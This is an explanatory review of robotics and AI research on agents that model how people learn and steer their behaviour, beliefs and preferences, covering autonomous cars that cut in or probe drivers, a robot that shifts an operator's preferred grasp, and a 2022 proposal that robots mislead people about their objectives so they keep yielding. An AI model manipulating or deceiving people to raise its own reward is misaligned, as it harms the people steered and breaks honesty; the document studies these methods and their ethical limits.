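# Agents that model how people learn and steer how they adapt

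## What does it mean to steer how a person adapts?

People change how they act around a machine as they gain experience with it. Drivers learn which cars give way. Someone who moves a robot arm by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, learns how the arm lags behind the hand. Much of that experience comes from the machine's behaviour, so that behaviour shapes what people learn. Over the past decade, researchers in robotics and AI have built agents that make use of this. Such an agent models how a person will change in response to it and picks actions that push the change in a direction its designers have chosen to reward. The experiments mostly involve driving, shared control of robot arms, and games.

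*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) opens with an imaginary case that contains most of the ideas. An autonomous car and a commuter share a route and meet every day. The car's job is to slow the drivers around it when there is heavy traffic or construction ahead. At the first meeting the car brakes, and the commuter, still cautious around it, brakes too. But the commuter sees no reason for the braking, so the next day they drive around the car. Braking slowed the commuter once but made them harder to slow the next time. A car that evaluates each encounter separately won't account for that loss. If it considers its total results over many encounters, it can do better by first getting the commuter to trust and follow it, then slowing down gradually when there are roadworks ahead.

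*Influence* here means a change in a person's behaviour that the agent's actions cause and that raises the agent's expected reward. *Steering* is influence that the agent selects by predicting how the person will change. A car that brakes because it predicts that the commuter will brake too is steering, but only for a few seconds. To steer how the commuter *adapts*, the car has to plan for how its actions today will change the commuter's driving on later days.

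### Four things an agent can change

The most immediate thing an agent can steer is the person's next action. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that predicts how a driver will respond to each manoeuvre and uses those predictions to choose one. The car merges in front of a driver to slow them down, blocks two lanes to move them into a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that they go first. These moves came out of the optimisation and were not programmed as signals.

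An agent may also want a person to take a particular action because of what it reveals about them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had a car probe a driver to learn their driving style or how attentive they were. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, had robots guide people towards situations where different goals call for different moves. Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays fixed, and the robot changes only how early that goal becomes clear.

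A *strategy* is a general way of behaving that lasts longer than a single action, such as following the autonomous car or avoiding it. The commuter who drives around the car on Tuesday has changed strategy. Xie and colleagues treat the strategy as constant within an encounter but liable to change between encounters. They call it a latent strategy because the car senses only speed and steering angle and has to infer the strategy from them. The latent dynamics are the rule by which the strategy changes after an encounter.

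A person's strategy usually depends on a belief. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) studies an autonomous car that repeatedly has to merge into the lane of the same driver. The car's controller tracks two hidden quantities: the driver's belief about the car, which changes slowly and ranges from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive), and the driver's strategy, which changes quickly and weighs getting ahead against avoiding a collision. A driver who has come to believe that the car will back off tends to speed up and block the merge. The controller therefore tries to influence the belief, which should then change the strategy.

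In a plainer example from teleoperation, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, gave people a robot arm whose motion had a constant bias in one direction. A new operator's internal model, the beliefs about the arm that they currently act on, doesn't include the bias. The robot exaggerated the bias at the start so that operators would correct their internal model sooner.

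The last thing a robot can steer is what the person wants. Tian and colleagues also simulated an operator who prefers to move a robot arm to a cup in a straight line. The robot has information that grasps on that path tend to fail and that coming down from above works better. The robot and the operator each contribute half of every motion command, and the robot uses its half to push towards the path from above until the simulated operator comes to prefer it. The robot was rewarded only for doing the task well and intervening little, so the persuasion resulted from planning with a model in which preferences can change. The simulated operators were programmed to update their preferences in a set way, so the result shows what such a planner does with people who adapt that way, but not whether real operators do.

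The distinctions between these targets aren't sharp. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their simulated operator could be seen as having one fixed deeper goal and only switching subgoals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens.

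The distinctions are still worth keeping because they affect how anyone could check whether a change was good. Measuring the arm shows whether a belief about its bias is right. A belief about whether a car will yield concerns the agent's own future behavior, so the agent can make it true, make it false or keep the person uncertain. A changed preference alters the standard the person would use to judge the change.

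### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this work uses the same four concepts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and headings of two cars. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering or accelerating. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome; for a car, it might combine distance travelled with the gap to the nearest vehicle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state.

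A Markov decision process, or MDP, ties these together. In the standard form that Carroll and colleagues restate, it has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of arriving in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps *H*:

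E[ Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ], summed over *t* = 0, …, *H* − 1.

Reinforcement learning is one way to find such a policy. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy towards actions that earned more, often without explicitly modelling the transition function.

Tian and colleagues include the person's internal model in the state. Each state is a pair (*x*, *θ*), where *x* describes the physical world and *θ* the person's current internal model, and the transition function updates both. A simpler approach is to build the person's behaviour into the transition function as a fixed fact, such as "if the car cuts in, the driver behind brakes four times out of five". An agent with that model can exploit the driver's braking, but it can't represent a driver who will brake less often next week. When the internal model is part of the state, the agent's actions can change the person's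 mind as well as the physical world, and a reward-maximising policy will change the person's mind whenever doing so increases expected reward.

In practice no agent can read *θ* directly. When part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the agent has to work with probabilities that it revises as it watches. In Ghose and colleagues' cooking task, for example, making pancakes and making muffins begin with much the same steps. Suppose the robot starts at 50% for each. The person mixes batter, which is equally likely either way, so the estimate stays at 50%. If the person then reaches for a frying pan, and that is nine times as likely for someone making pancakes as for someone making muffins, the probability of pancakes rises to 90%. Roboticists call this running estimate the robot's "belief", which is easy to confuse with the person's own beliefs.

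### Reacting, predicting and causing

An agent that *reacts* responds to what the person is doing now and has no model of how they will act differently next time. An agent that *predicts* forecasts the person's next strategy and prepares the best reply to it. An agent that *plans to cause* the change uses the same forecast to choose its current action, so that the person's next strategy will be convenient for the agent.

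Xie and colleagues compared all three. In their simplest simulation, the agent has to reach a hidden target on a circle. After each round, the target moves a step clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and a step counterclockwise if it finished outside. The predicting agent learned this rule and went accurately to the target every time, however far the target had moved. The planning agent, which they call LILI, deliberately stopped short or overshot. This kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, so its trips were shorter and its total reward was higher. Both agents learn to forecast the partner's strategy, but the predicting agent maximises its reward within the current round, while LILI maximises it across rounds.

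They then moved to air hockey between two robot arms, with a striker that always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save. A reacting agent, trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on guarding one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI stopped 91%. To test for steering, the researchers added a reward bonus for saves on the left. Against the predicting agent, the striker spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right. Against LILI, it shot left 41% of the time, not far below the maximum of 50% for a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row. Average reward per round was 1.15 for LILI and 1.0 for the predicting agent.

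That paper has less evidence from people. One expert player took 40 shots at each of two agents. The reacting agent saved 18 and the predicting agent saved 29. LILI wasn't tested in this match because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when humans shot imperfectly. The paper's evidence for prediction with people therefore comes from one player who followed a simple rule, and its evidence for steering comes only from play against a machine.

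The same agent can fall into different classes for different targets. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues contrast their planner with the traditional autonomous car, which predicts where other drivers are heading and stays out of their way. Their car plans to cause the driver's next action, but it assumes that the driver maximises a fixed reward function. It can therefore plan to make a driver brake on Monday, but it doesn't account for how that encounter might affect the driver's lane change on Tuesday.

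An assistive robot can also perform worse when it ignores adaptation. Tian and colleagues compared their cup-and-tray planner with a helper that did not model how people learn. That helper pushed too weakly to change the simulated operator's mind, lost reward as the two worked against each other, and eventually just executed the operator's commands. The planner that modelled learning intervened more at the start and less later.

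### A formal definition of influence

The most careful definition in this literature comes from Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. It applies where agent and person are interdependent, meaning that the actions of each affect the reward of the other. They may be collaborating, competing or doing some of both. Let the agent start with a policy π₀ and the person with a baseline policy *h*₀. A new agent policy π′ is influential if

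1. π′ has a higher expected cumulative reward than π₀, and
2. the person, when interacting with π′, follows a policy different from *h*₀.

In one example, a car meant to keep a driver at a safe speed first plans to stay in the right lane while the driver speeds along the left. Under the new policy, the car merges into the left lane, the driver becomes defensive, and the car's reward goes up. The requirement on reward rules out cases where a robot startles a pedestrian without increasing its reward, and the requirement on the person rules out cases where an agent only gets better at a part of the task that involves nobody else.

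*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) used a looser definition, counting as influence any actions that emerge from the robot's optimal policy and cause nearby people to change their behaviour. The 2025 definition sensibly drops the optimality requirement, since few planners can find an optimal policy. But its formal conditions also leave out the word "cause". Taken literally, they would hold if the agent improved for one reason and the person changed for another, though the surrounding text makes clear that the change in the person is supposed to produce the agent's improvement.

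In the formal set-up, a person's policy maps the whole history of an interaction to an action. A driver who has always braked for anyone cutting in is therefore following the same policy when they brake for the robot. If influence strictly means changing a person's policy, the robot hasn't influenced them. It seems better to ask whether the agent's actions changed the person's *behaviour*, so that such cases count as influence.

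Neither condition depends on whether the person is better off. The set-up gives the person a reward function, but the test doesn't use it. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot counts as influencing its operator. Its reward rises as the operator's internal model gets closer to the arm's true physics, and the operator's control improves too. A con artist who tells a lie and collects the money also counts as influencing the victim, because the con artist ends up with more than before and the victim acts differently than they otherwise would have.

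Real systems fall in between. The 2022 paper proposes that robots may "mislead" people about their objectives, for instance about whether a car is trying to avoid a collision, so that people might keep yielding as they adapt. Driving and drone studies have since tested whether this works. Mun and colleagues measured how it feels to the people being influenced. Thirty people in a driving simulator each went through 20 merges with every controller. The controller built purely for influence held drivers back better than the one that yielded predictably. But on a seven-point scale, median comfort was 2 with the influencing controller and 5 with the predictable one, and the medians for trust were the same.

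In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues summarized their definition as robots improving their performance "while manipulating the human's behavior", without implying that this is wrong. Ethical accounts of manipulation, by contrast, use the word only for influence that wrongs someone. They disagree about whether it is wrong because it is hidden, because of the intent behind it, because it causes harm or because it bypasses the person's reasoning.

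## How does an agent plan for a person's next move?

A self-driving car about to merge has to predict what the driver in the next lane will do, but what that driver does depends on how the car merges. One way to handle this is to treat the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent moves first as the leader, and the driver, as the follower, sees the move and responds as well as they can.

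### A merging game

Suppose the car can merge ahead of the driver or wait, and the driver can yield or pass. Each cell gives invented payoffs, the car's first and then the driver's.

| | Driver yields | Driver passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the car commits first and merges, the driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by carrying on and crashing, so the driver yields and the car gets 3. If the car commits to waiting, the driver gets 3 by passing and 0 by yielding, so the driver passes and the car gets 1. The car therefore does better by merging.

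If the driver moves first and commits to passing, perhaps by accelerating until it is too late to brake, the car gets −10 for merging and 1 for waiting. It therefore waits, and the driver gets 3. The driver would get only 1 by committing to yield, so the driver commits to passing.

The payoffs are the same in both cases, and whoever commits first gets the outcome they prefer. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own move, so the payoffs alone don't determine who goes first. A planner that treats the car as the leader assumes that the car goes first.

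That assumption holds only if the driver notices the car. A driver looking at a phone will keep going whatever the car does. If the driver notices the car with probability *p*, merging has an expected value of 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) for the car, and waiting has a value of 1. Merging is the better choice only when *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%.

The car also has to follow through on its commitment. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated games in which the follower has to infer the leader's strategy. It includes a simulator experiment at a T-intersection, where the autonomous car made an emergency stop if neither it nor the human stopped. That is the right design, but a driver who knew about it could pull out in front of the car every time.

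### From two moves to a steering wheel

Real cars choose steering and acceleration continuously. Let *x*₀ be the current state of both cars, *u*_R the car's controls over the next *N* time steps, and *u*_H the driver's controls over the same steps. *R*_R and *R*_H are their total rewards. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016 solves two problems, one inside the other:

*u*_H\*(*x*₀, *u*_R) = arg max over *u*_H of *R*_H(*x*₀, *u*_R, *u*_H)

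*u*_R\* = arg max over *u*_R of *R*_R(*x*₀, *u*_R, *u*_H\*(*x*₀, *u*_R))

The first line gives the driver's best reply to one candidate plan. The second selects the plan that gives the car the most reward, assuming the driver makes the best reply to it. The car carries out only the first step of that plan, then plans again from its new position, a method called model predictive control.

In her dissertation on this work, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) explains why the planner doesn't solve the full two-player game. Doing so would take too much computation, a game can have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks. So the modelled driver takes the car's plan as given and never tries to influence the car. The model also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for all *N* steps. Sadigh argues that the horizon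 is short enough for a driver to extrapolate, but concedes that the model would fail in adversarial settings.

Similar planning works when the agent and the person share a goal. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes robots that account for a collaborator's shortsightedness by choosing actions that guide the person towards a better joint plan than they would have reached alone.

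#### Learning what the driver wants

The planner needs *R*_H, and drivers can't simply write it down. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The method treats the driver as someone who usually, but not always, picks high-reward trajectories:

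*P*(*u*_H | *x*₀, *w*) = exp(*R*_H(*x*₀, *u*_R, *u*_H)) / ∫ exp(*R*_H(*x*₀, *u*_R, *ũ*_H)) d*ũ*_H

Here *w* is the list of weights, and the integral runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken. A trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as probable. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The recordings came from a single person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars on precomputed routes. The planner then used that person's weights for everybody.

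#### Computing the plan

Checking every possible plan would take far too long. The planner starts from a candidate and improves it by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the car's reward fastest. A change of plan affects that reward directly and also through the driver's reply:

d*R*_R/d*u*_R = ∂*R*_R/∂*u*_R + (∂*R*_R/∂*u*_H)(∂*u*_H\*/∂*u*_R)

The awkward term is the last one, which measures how far the driver's best reply moves when the car's plan moves. At a best reply, no small change helps the driver, so ∂*R*_H/∂*u*_H = 0. Differentiating that condition gives

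∂*u*_H\*/∂*u*_R = −[∂²*R*_H/∂*u*_H²]⁻¹ [∂²*R*_H/∂*u*_H∂*u*_R].

For example, let *h* be the driver's speed and *r* how far the car has edged into the driver's lane, and suppose *R*_H = −(*h* − 30)² − 2*rh*. The driver likes a speed of 30, but the penalty for speed grows as the car moves over. Both second derivatives are −2, so the formula gives −1, meaning the driver slows by one unit for each extra unit the car edges in. Solving directly for the driver's best speed gives *h* = 30 − *r*, which has the same slope.

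With this gradient, a standard optimiser called L-BFGS could produce plans in close to real time. It finds a plan that no small change would improve, which may not be the best plan overall. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* still describes solving the nested problem in real time as computationally challenging.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

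Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a top-down simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward resembled the one learned from the demonstrator, which favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for having a particular effect on the driver.

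- To slow the driver down, they penalised the car for the square of the driver's speed. The car merged in front, and drivers' squared speed was lower than in the control condition (*F*(1, 160) = 228.54).
- To move the driver sideways, they rewarded the driver's position to the left in one version and to the right in another. The car occupied two lanes, and drivers shifted in the rewarded direction each time (*F*(2, 227) = 55.58).
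- To send the driver through an intersection first, they rewarded the car for that outcome, and significantly more drivers went first (*χ*²(1, 129) = 106.41).

All three results had *p* < 0.0001, so the effects were very unlikely to be chance, though p-values don't measure how large the effects were. Drivers moved in the predicted direction but didn't match the simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

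Because the two conditions differed only in the car's reward, the study shows that designers can use the reward to produce a chosen effect on a driver. The car may also affect drivers when designers don't intend it to. For example, the planner has the car cut in front of a driver when its only task is to reach its own destination sooner. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle, which gives manufacturers a reason to use such planners even if they don't want to influence drivers.

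*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* tested 19 people in a driving simulator, where they had to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated car. In some encounters, the car slowed briefly and then returned to its original speed. Even this slight deceleration affected the drivers' decisions.

There is less evidence of this kind than the number of published controllers would suggest. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) criticizes researchers for testing such controllers mainly in simulations without human drivers, and for judging them by the car's speed, safety margins and computing time. Sadigh and colleagues did test their controller on people, but they measured speed, position and who crossed first, not whether the drivers minded.

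### Acting to find out

A planner that uses the same weights for every driver will sometimes cut in front of someone who isn't going to brake. In the merging game, the car should merge only if the probability that the driver is paying attention is at least about 85%. If that probability starts at 50%, merging is worth −3.5 and the car should wait. But suppose the car first edges over the line, and attentive drivers are nine times as likely as distracted ones to slow down when it does. If this driver slows down, the probability rises to 90% and merging is worth 1.7, which is more than waiting is worth.

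*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that finds such probes itself. Its reward includes the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 guess and about 0.47 bits for 90–10. A second term covers the ordinary task, so the car keeps avoiding collisions while it probes.

Eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. These moves distinguished attentive from distracted drivers more accurately than passive observation did. Once the car had identified a driver as distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less or reversed to make room.

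*Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) describes a more general version of the problem, in which a leader has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower and provokes responses that help distinguish between those hypotheses.

### Critical decision points

Ghose and colleagues start from the situation rather than the probe. They call states where different goals call for different moves *critical decision points*. In other states, a person would do the same thing whatever their goal, so watching them reveals nothing about that goal.

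The robot begins with a list of possible goals and, for each goal *g*, a bank of policies that describe ways a person might pursue it. Averaging the policies in a bank gives π̄_g(*a* | *s*, *H*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* after history *H* if the goal is *g*. The disagreement at a state is the sum over all pairs of goals,

*M*(*s*, *H*) = Σ_{*i*<*j*} *D*(π̄_{*g*ᵢ}, π̄_{*g*ⱼ}),

where *D* is any symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A state counts as a critical decision point when *M* exceeds a chosen threshold.

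For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. While the person is fetching vegetables, the predicted actions are the same for both goals, so *M* is close to 0. Once everything is on the counter, the kale has to go into the bowl or the pan. Suppose someone making salad uses the bowl 90% of the time and someone making stew uses it 10% of the time. If *D* is total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences), *M* is now 0.8.

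After each human action *a*, the robot updates the probability *b*(*g*) of each goal by Bayes' rule, the same calculation as in the pancake example:

*b*_t(*g*) = π̄_g(*a* | *s*, *H*) *b*_{t−1}(*g*) / Σ_{*g*′} π̄_{*g*′}(*a* | *s*, *H*) *b*_{t−1}(*g*′)

To choose an action, the robot builds a tree of alternating robot and human moves, predicting the human moves from the goal it currently estimates to be most likely. It scores the end of each branch on task progress and on how much the person's next move would reveal about their goal. It then takes the first step along the best branch and rebuilds the tree after the person moves. In the kitchen, this favours actions that suit many recipes. The robot fetches the remaining salad and stew ingredients and leaves the person to make the choice that distinguishes the two dishes.

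The published algorithm adds *M* to a cost that the robot minimises, which taken literally would steer people away from critical decision points. The cooking version avoids this problem by using the cosine similarity between the goal probabilities implied by past actions and those implied by a possible future. Similarity is low when that future would change the robot's estimate a lot, so it makes sense to minimise it.

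#### Results in the kitchen

The main cooking test was a simulation with 30 recipes, averaging 18.7 steps. The table gives the average number of extra steps the simulated pair needed.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the action history | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers goals without seeking revealing states | 11.0 |

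The full method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of a recipe and its last wrong guess around the middle. According to Ghose and colleagues, the information-gain planner did worse because it tried to narrow down the goals quickly, even towards the wrong one, and fetched ingredients that the recipe didn't need.

These margins are large, but the simulated cook was easy to predict. It followed valid recipe sequences without mistakes, and Ghose and colleagues had trained the robot's goal predictor on 300,000 valid sequences for the same recipes.

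In two physical case studies, one of the researchers cooked with a robot arm and described each action aloud. The full method took one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three extra steps, compared with eight to ten.

#### Results in hide-and-seek

In the second task, a robot seeker had to catch a hider who was secretly following one of several routes. The seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider evade towards a critical decision point, and then moved out of view. When the hider resumed its route, the seeker watched which way it went and set off to intercept it.

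In simulation, this method caught the hider faster in all four environments than searching at random or chasing it by closing the distance. Chasing worked poorly because the seeker kept triggering evasions that hid the hider's underlying route. In a test with physical robots, a researcher steered the hider along six assigned routes, five times each. The full method took 27 time steps on average, random search took 39 steps more than that, and chasing took 24 more.

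In both tasks, only members of the research team faced the robot. The trials show that the method runs on real hardware, but not whether the robot could as easily predict the moves of someone who has no stake in the project, chooses their own goal and makes ordinary mistakes.

### A partner who reacts but never learns

All these planners assume that the person responds to the agent without learning from it. The person's best reply *u*_H\* depends only on where the cars are and what the autonomous car plans to do next, so the planner predicts the same braking at the thirtieth merge as at the first. Sagheb and colleagues criticize all Stackelberg planners for this. When they tested one over repeated drives, people yielded at first but later learned to ignore or avoid the car.

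Because of this omission, the planner also fails to account for a possible loss. In the merging game, a driver who has lost out several times might start accelerating early, which amounts to committing first and cuts the car's payoff from 3 to 1.

Planners that gather information have the same gap. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed, so the probe would change the trait it was meant to measure. In hide-and-seek, the modelled hider resumes its route whenever the seeker drops out of sight. A human player who had lost that way a few times might stay put. To plan for that, the seeker would need a model of the player's expectations and how each round changes them.

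## How can the way a person learns be written as a model?

Someone who keeps losing to the same trick will eventually change how they play. To predict when, an agent can treat learning as a dynamical system, the kind of model engineers use for a pendulum or a moving car. The state is the person's internal model *θ*, and observations move it:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*θ*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is what the person observes at step *t*, and *f* is the learning dynamics. An agent can't change *θ* directly, but its actions affect what the person observes. Sagheb and colleagues also model behaviour, using short-term dynamics for how a person reacts to the robot now and long-term dynamics for how the encounter changes their later reactions.

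The difficulty is choosing *f*. Psychologists have proposed many rules, which differ mainly in how far a single surprise moves the learner.

### Rules from psychology

Suppose an automated aid has been right 18 times out of 20 and then makes a mistake. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible value of the aid's reliability, *θ*, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each case, as Ghose and colleagues' robot did with the cook's possible goals. If the learner initially considered all reliabilities equally likely, its estimate after 20 cases is 19/22, or 86%. The mistake lowers it to 19/23, or 83%. Each new case changes the estimate less as the learner gains experience.

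People do accumulate evidence in roughly this way. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, 151 people watched beads drawn from a hidden box and estimated which box it was. Their estimates moved towards the right answer with each bead, and moved faster when the beads were stronger evidence. But people don't always give old and new evidence the weights that Bayes' rule requires. *Transdiagnostic Anxiety-Related Increases in Information Sampling are Associated With Altered Valuation* therefore uses a version with adjustable weights:

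new belief = *ω*₁ × old belief + *ω*₂ × strength of the new evidence

When beliefs are expressed as log odds, setting both weights to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A value of *ω*₁ below 1 describes someone who gives less weight to evidence as it gets older.

Fading helps explain how people judge machines. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which people classified ships with an automated aid and, after every case, estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. The aid's reliability changed without warning. People's estimates followed these changes with a lag and depended heavily on the aid's latest result. A Bayesian who assumes that reliability is fixed can't behave like this, because their estimate doesn't depend on the order of past successes and failures.

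An error-correcting learner does give recent events more weight. This learner moves the estimate by a fraction *α* of the gap between what happened and what they expected:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *α*(*o*ₜ − *θ*ₜ)

Psychologists call this the delta rule and *α* the learning rate. With *α* = 0.3, one mistake by the aid lowers an estimate of 86% to 60%. The latest observation has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one ten steps earlier less than 0.01.

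A fixed learning rate is awkward in a world that is mostly stable but sometimes changes abruptly. A low rate adapts too slowly after a change, and a high rate overreacts to chance the rest of the time. *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* uses a rate that adjusts:

*α*ₜ = Ωₜ + (1 − Ωₜ)*τ*ₜ

Ωₜ is the probability that the world has just changed, and *τ*ₜ measures how unsure the learner already was. If *τ*ₜ is 0.1, a learner who puts the chance of a change at 2% uses a learning rate of about 0.12, and one who puts it at 80% uses 0.82. This rule approximates full Bayesian updating, and earlier studies found that it accounts well for how people behave in changing environments.

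For physical skills, error correction usually takes the form of gradient updating: the learner shifts *θ* in the direction that would have made the latest experience less surprising. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* cites findings that people learn more from a trial with a larger error, and less when the disturbance varies between trials. But the effect of larger errors soon levels off. In *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, 96 people reached for a target while a cursor moved at a fixed angle to the target. They knew the cursor was misleading and were told to ignore it, yet everyone shown an offset adapted to it. The rate of adaptation rose with the angle only up to about 4.4 degrees. A robot would therefore gain little from exaggerating an error beyond that angle for this involuntary kind of learning.

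#### Learners who ignore small surprises

A threshold learner would keep their estimate of the aid's reliability at 86% after one mistake, and perhaps after several. Once the evidence against 86% is strong enough, the estimate jumps. Strickland and colleagues include such a model, called "if it ain't broke", among their candidates. It came from experiments in which people tracked a changing probability and left their estimates alone for many trials at a time.

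In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) found that much of this pattern depends on how people report their estimates. Sixty participants each made 2,000 estimates of the share of blue rings in a box. Some had to move the cursor to a slider and drag it to change an estimate, while for others the slider followed the mouse. Nobody in the first two cells of the table knew that the contents of the box might change.

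| Condition | Average trials between changes |
|---|---|
| Not told of changes, dragged slider | 39.6 |
| Not told of changes, slider followed mouse | 7.9 |
| Told of changes, dragged slider | 10.1 |
| Told of changes, slider followed mouse | 5.0 |

Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people update an internal estimate continually, and that a separate process determines when they report it. That would be a problem for an agent that watches only behaviour, because a driver might be losing confidence in a car for weeks before doing anything differently.

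#### Learners who repeat what paid

A person can also adapt without forming any view of how the machine works. A driver who gets ahead by accelerating early may simply do it again. Reinforcement-learning models of people give each action *a* a value, correct that value after every reward *r*, and make higher-valued actions more likely:

*V*(*a*) ← *V*(*a*) + *α*(*r* − *V*(*a*))

These models have long been successful in psychology and neuroscience, but recent work has weakened the case for them. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best reinforcement-learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing its equations with neural networks, so that the update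 could take any form, raised this only to 60.8%. Giving the model a richer memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3%, the same as an unrestricted neural network.

What the learner remembers therefore mattered far more than the form of the update rule. People in the study favoured options whose payoff had just risen, as though they expected the trend to continue. A running average can't represent a trend, so an agent that tracks only the person's current estimate would miss it.

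Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people use reinforcement learning at all. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of whom had to learn which of three responses went with each of several images. When people had six images to learn at once, in most datasets they were almost no better at avoiding errors they had already made than errors they hadn't yet made. The best model combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow habit that strengthens whatever response the person gives, right or wrong. Working memory makes the right response more common and habit then reinforces it, so together they look like reinforcement learning. If Collins is right, an agent that gets someone to repeat an action may be building a habit even when the action brings no reward.

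#### Trust

Trust in automation is a person's willingness to rely on it when unsure. The person's estimate of its reliability is a large part of trust, but workload, risk and personality matter too. Among the earlier robotics models that Tian and colleagues list is one that treats trust as a linear system with random noise. In its simplest form, that means

trustₜ₊₁ = *a* × trustₜ + *b* × performanceₜ + noise

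where *a* is how much trust carries over and *b* how strongly performance affects it. Strickland and colleagues describe a more detailed model that adds cumulative experience, personal bias and different weights for different kinds of failure. It reproduced how often a group of people chose to trust an aid, but it was built for group averages.

Trust also affects what people observe. Someone who stops using an aid may never see it improve, so their distrust can continue after its cause is gone. The ship experiments didn't have this problem because participants learned whether the aid had been right even when they rejected its advice.

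### Learning the rule from data

Because there are so many candidate learning rules, Tian and colleagues inferred one from data instead of choosing it in advance. They recorded people operating an unfamiliar robot arm and looked for the rule that best explained how their commands changed.

To infer beliefs from commands, they had to assume how people act on their beliefs. Like the drivers in Sadigh and colleagues' model, their operator is *noisily optimal*, meaning that the probability of a command, *P*(*u* | *x*; *θ*), rises exponentially with its reward. This reward is *Q*(*x*, *u*; *θ*), the total the operator would expect from giving command *u* in state *x* and acting well afterwards, if *θ* were true. The same command can therefore become more or less likely as the person learns. The modeled operator doesn't reason about what the robot might do, and never tries a command just to learn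 something.

Let *φ* stand for the adjustable parameters of the learning rule. The method searches for the *φ*, and the starting belief *θ*₀, that make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

max over *φ*, *θ*₀ of Σ log *P*(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), summed over all time steps and recordings,

where *θ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*_φ(*θ*₀, *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₊₁, *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ).

In other words, the computer takes a candidate rule, uses it to compute what the operator would have believed at each moment, and checks how well those beliefs explain the operator's commands. Because the rule can use everything that has happened so far, it could represent the kind of memory that Eckstein and colleagues found. A planner using such a rule would strictly need the history in its state, as well as *x* and *θ*.

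Solving this directly is impractical because every change in *θ* changes the operator's best way to act, and finding it means solving a reinforcement-learning problem. A one-minute recording sampled ten times a second would require 600 solutions for every candidate rule. The optimiser must also compute how a small change in *θ* would affect each solution.

#### The linear-quadratic shortcut

Tian and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that the operator thinks of the arm as a linear system and has a quadratic reward:

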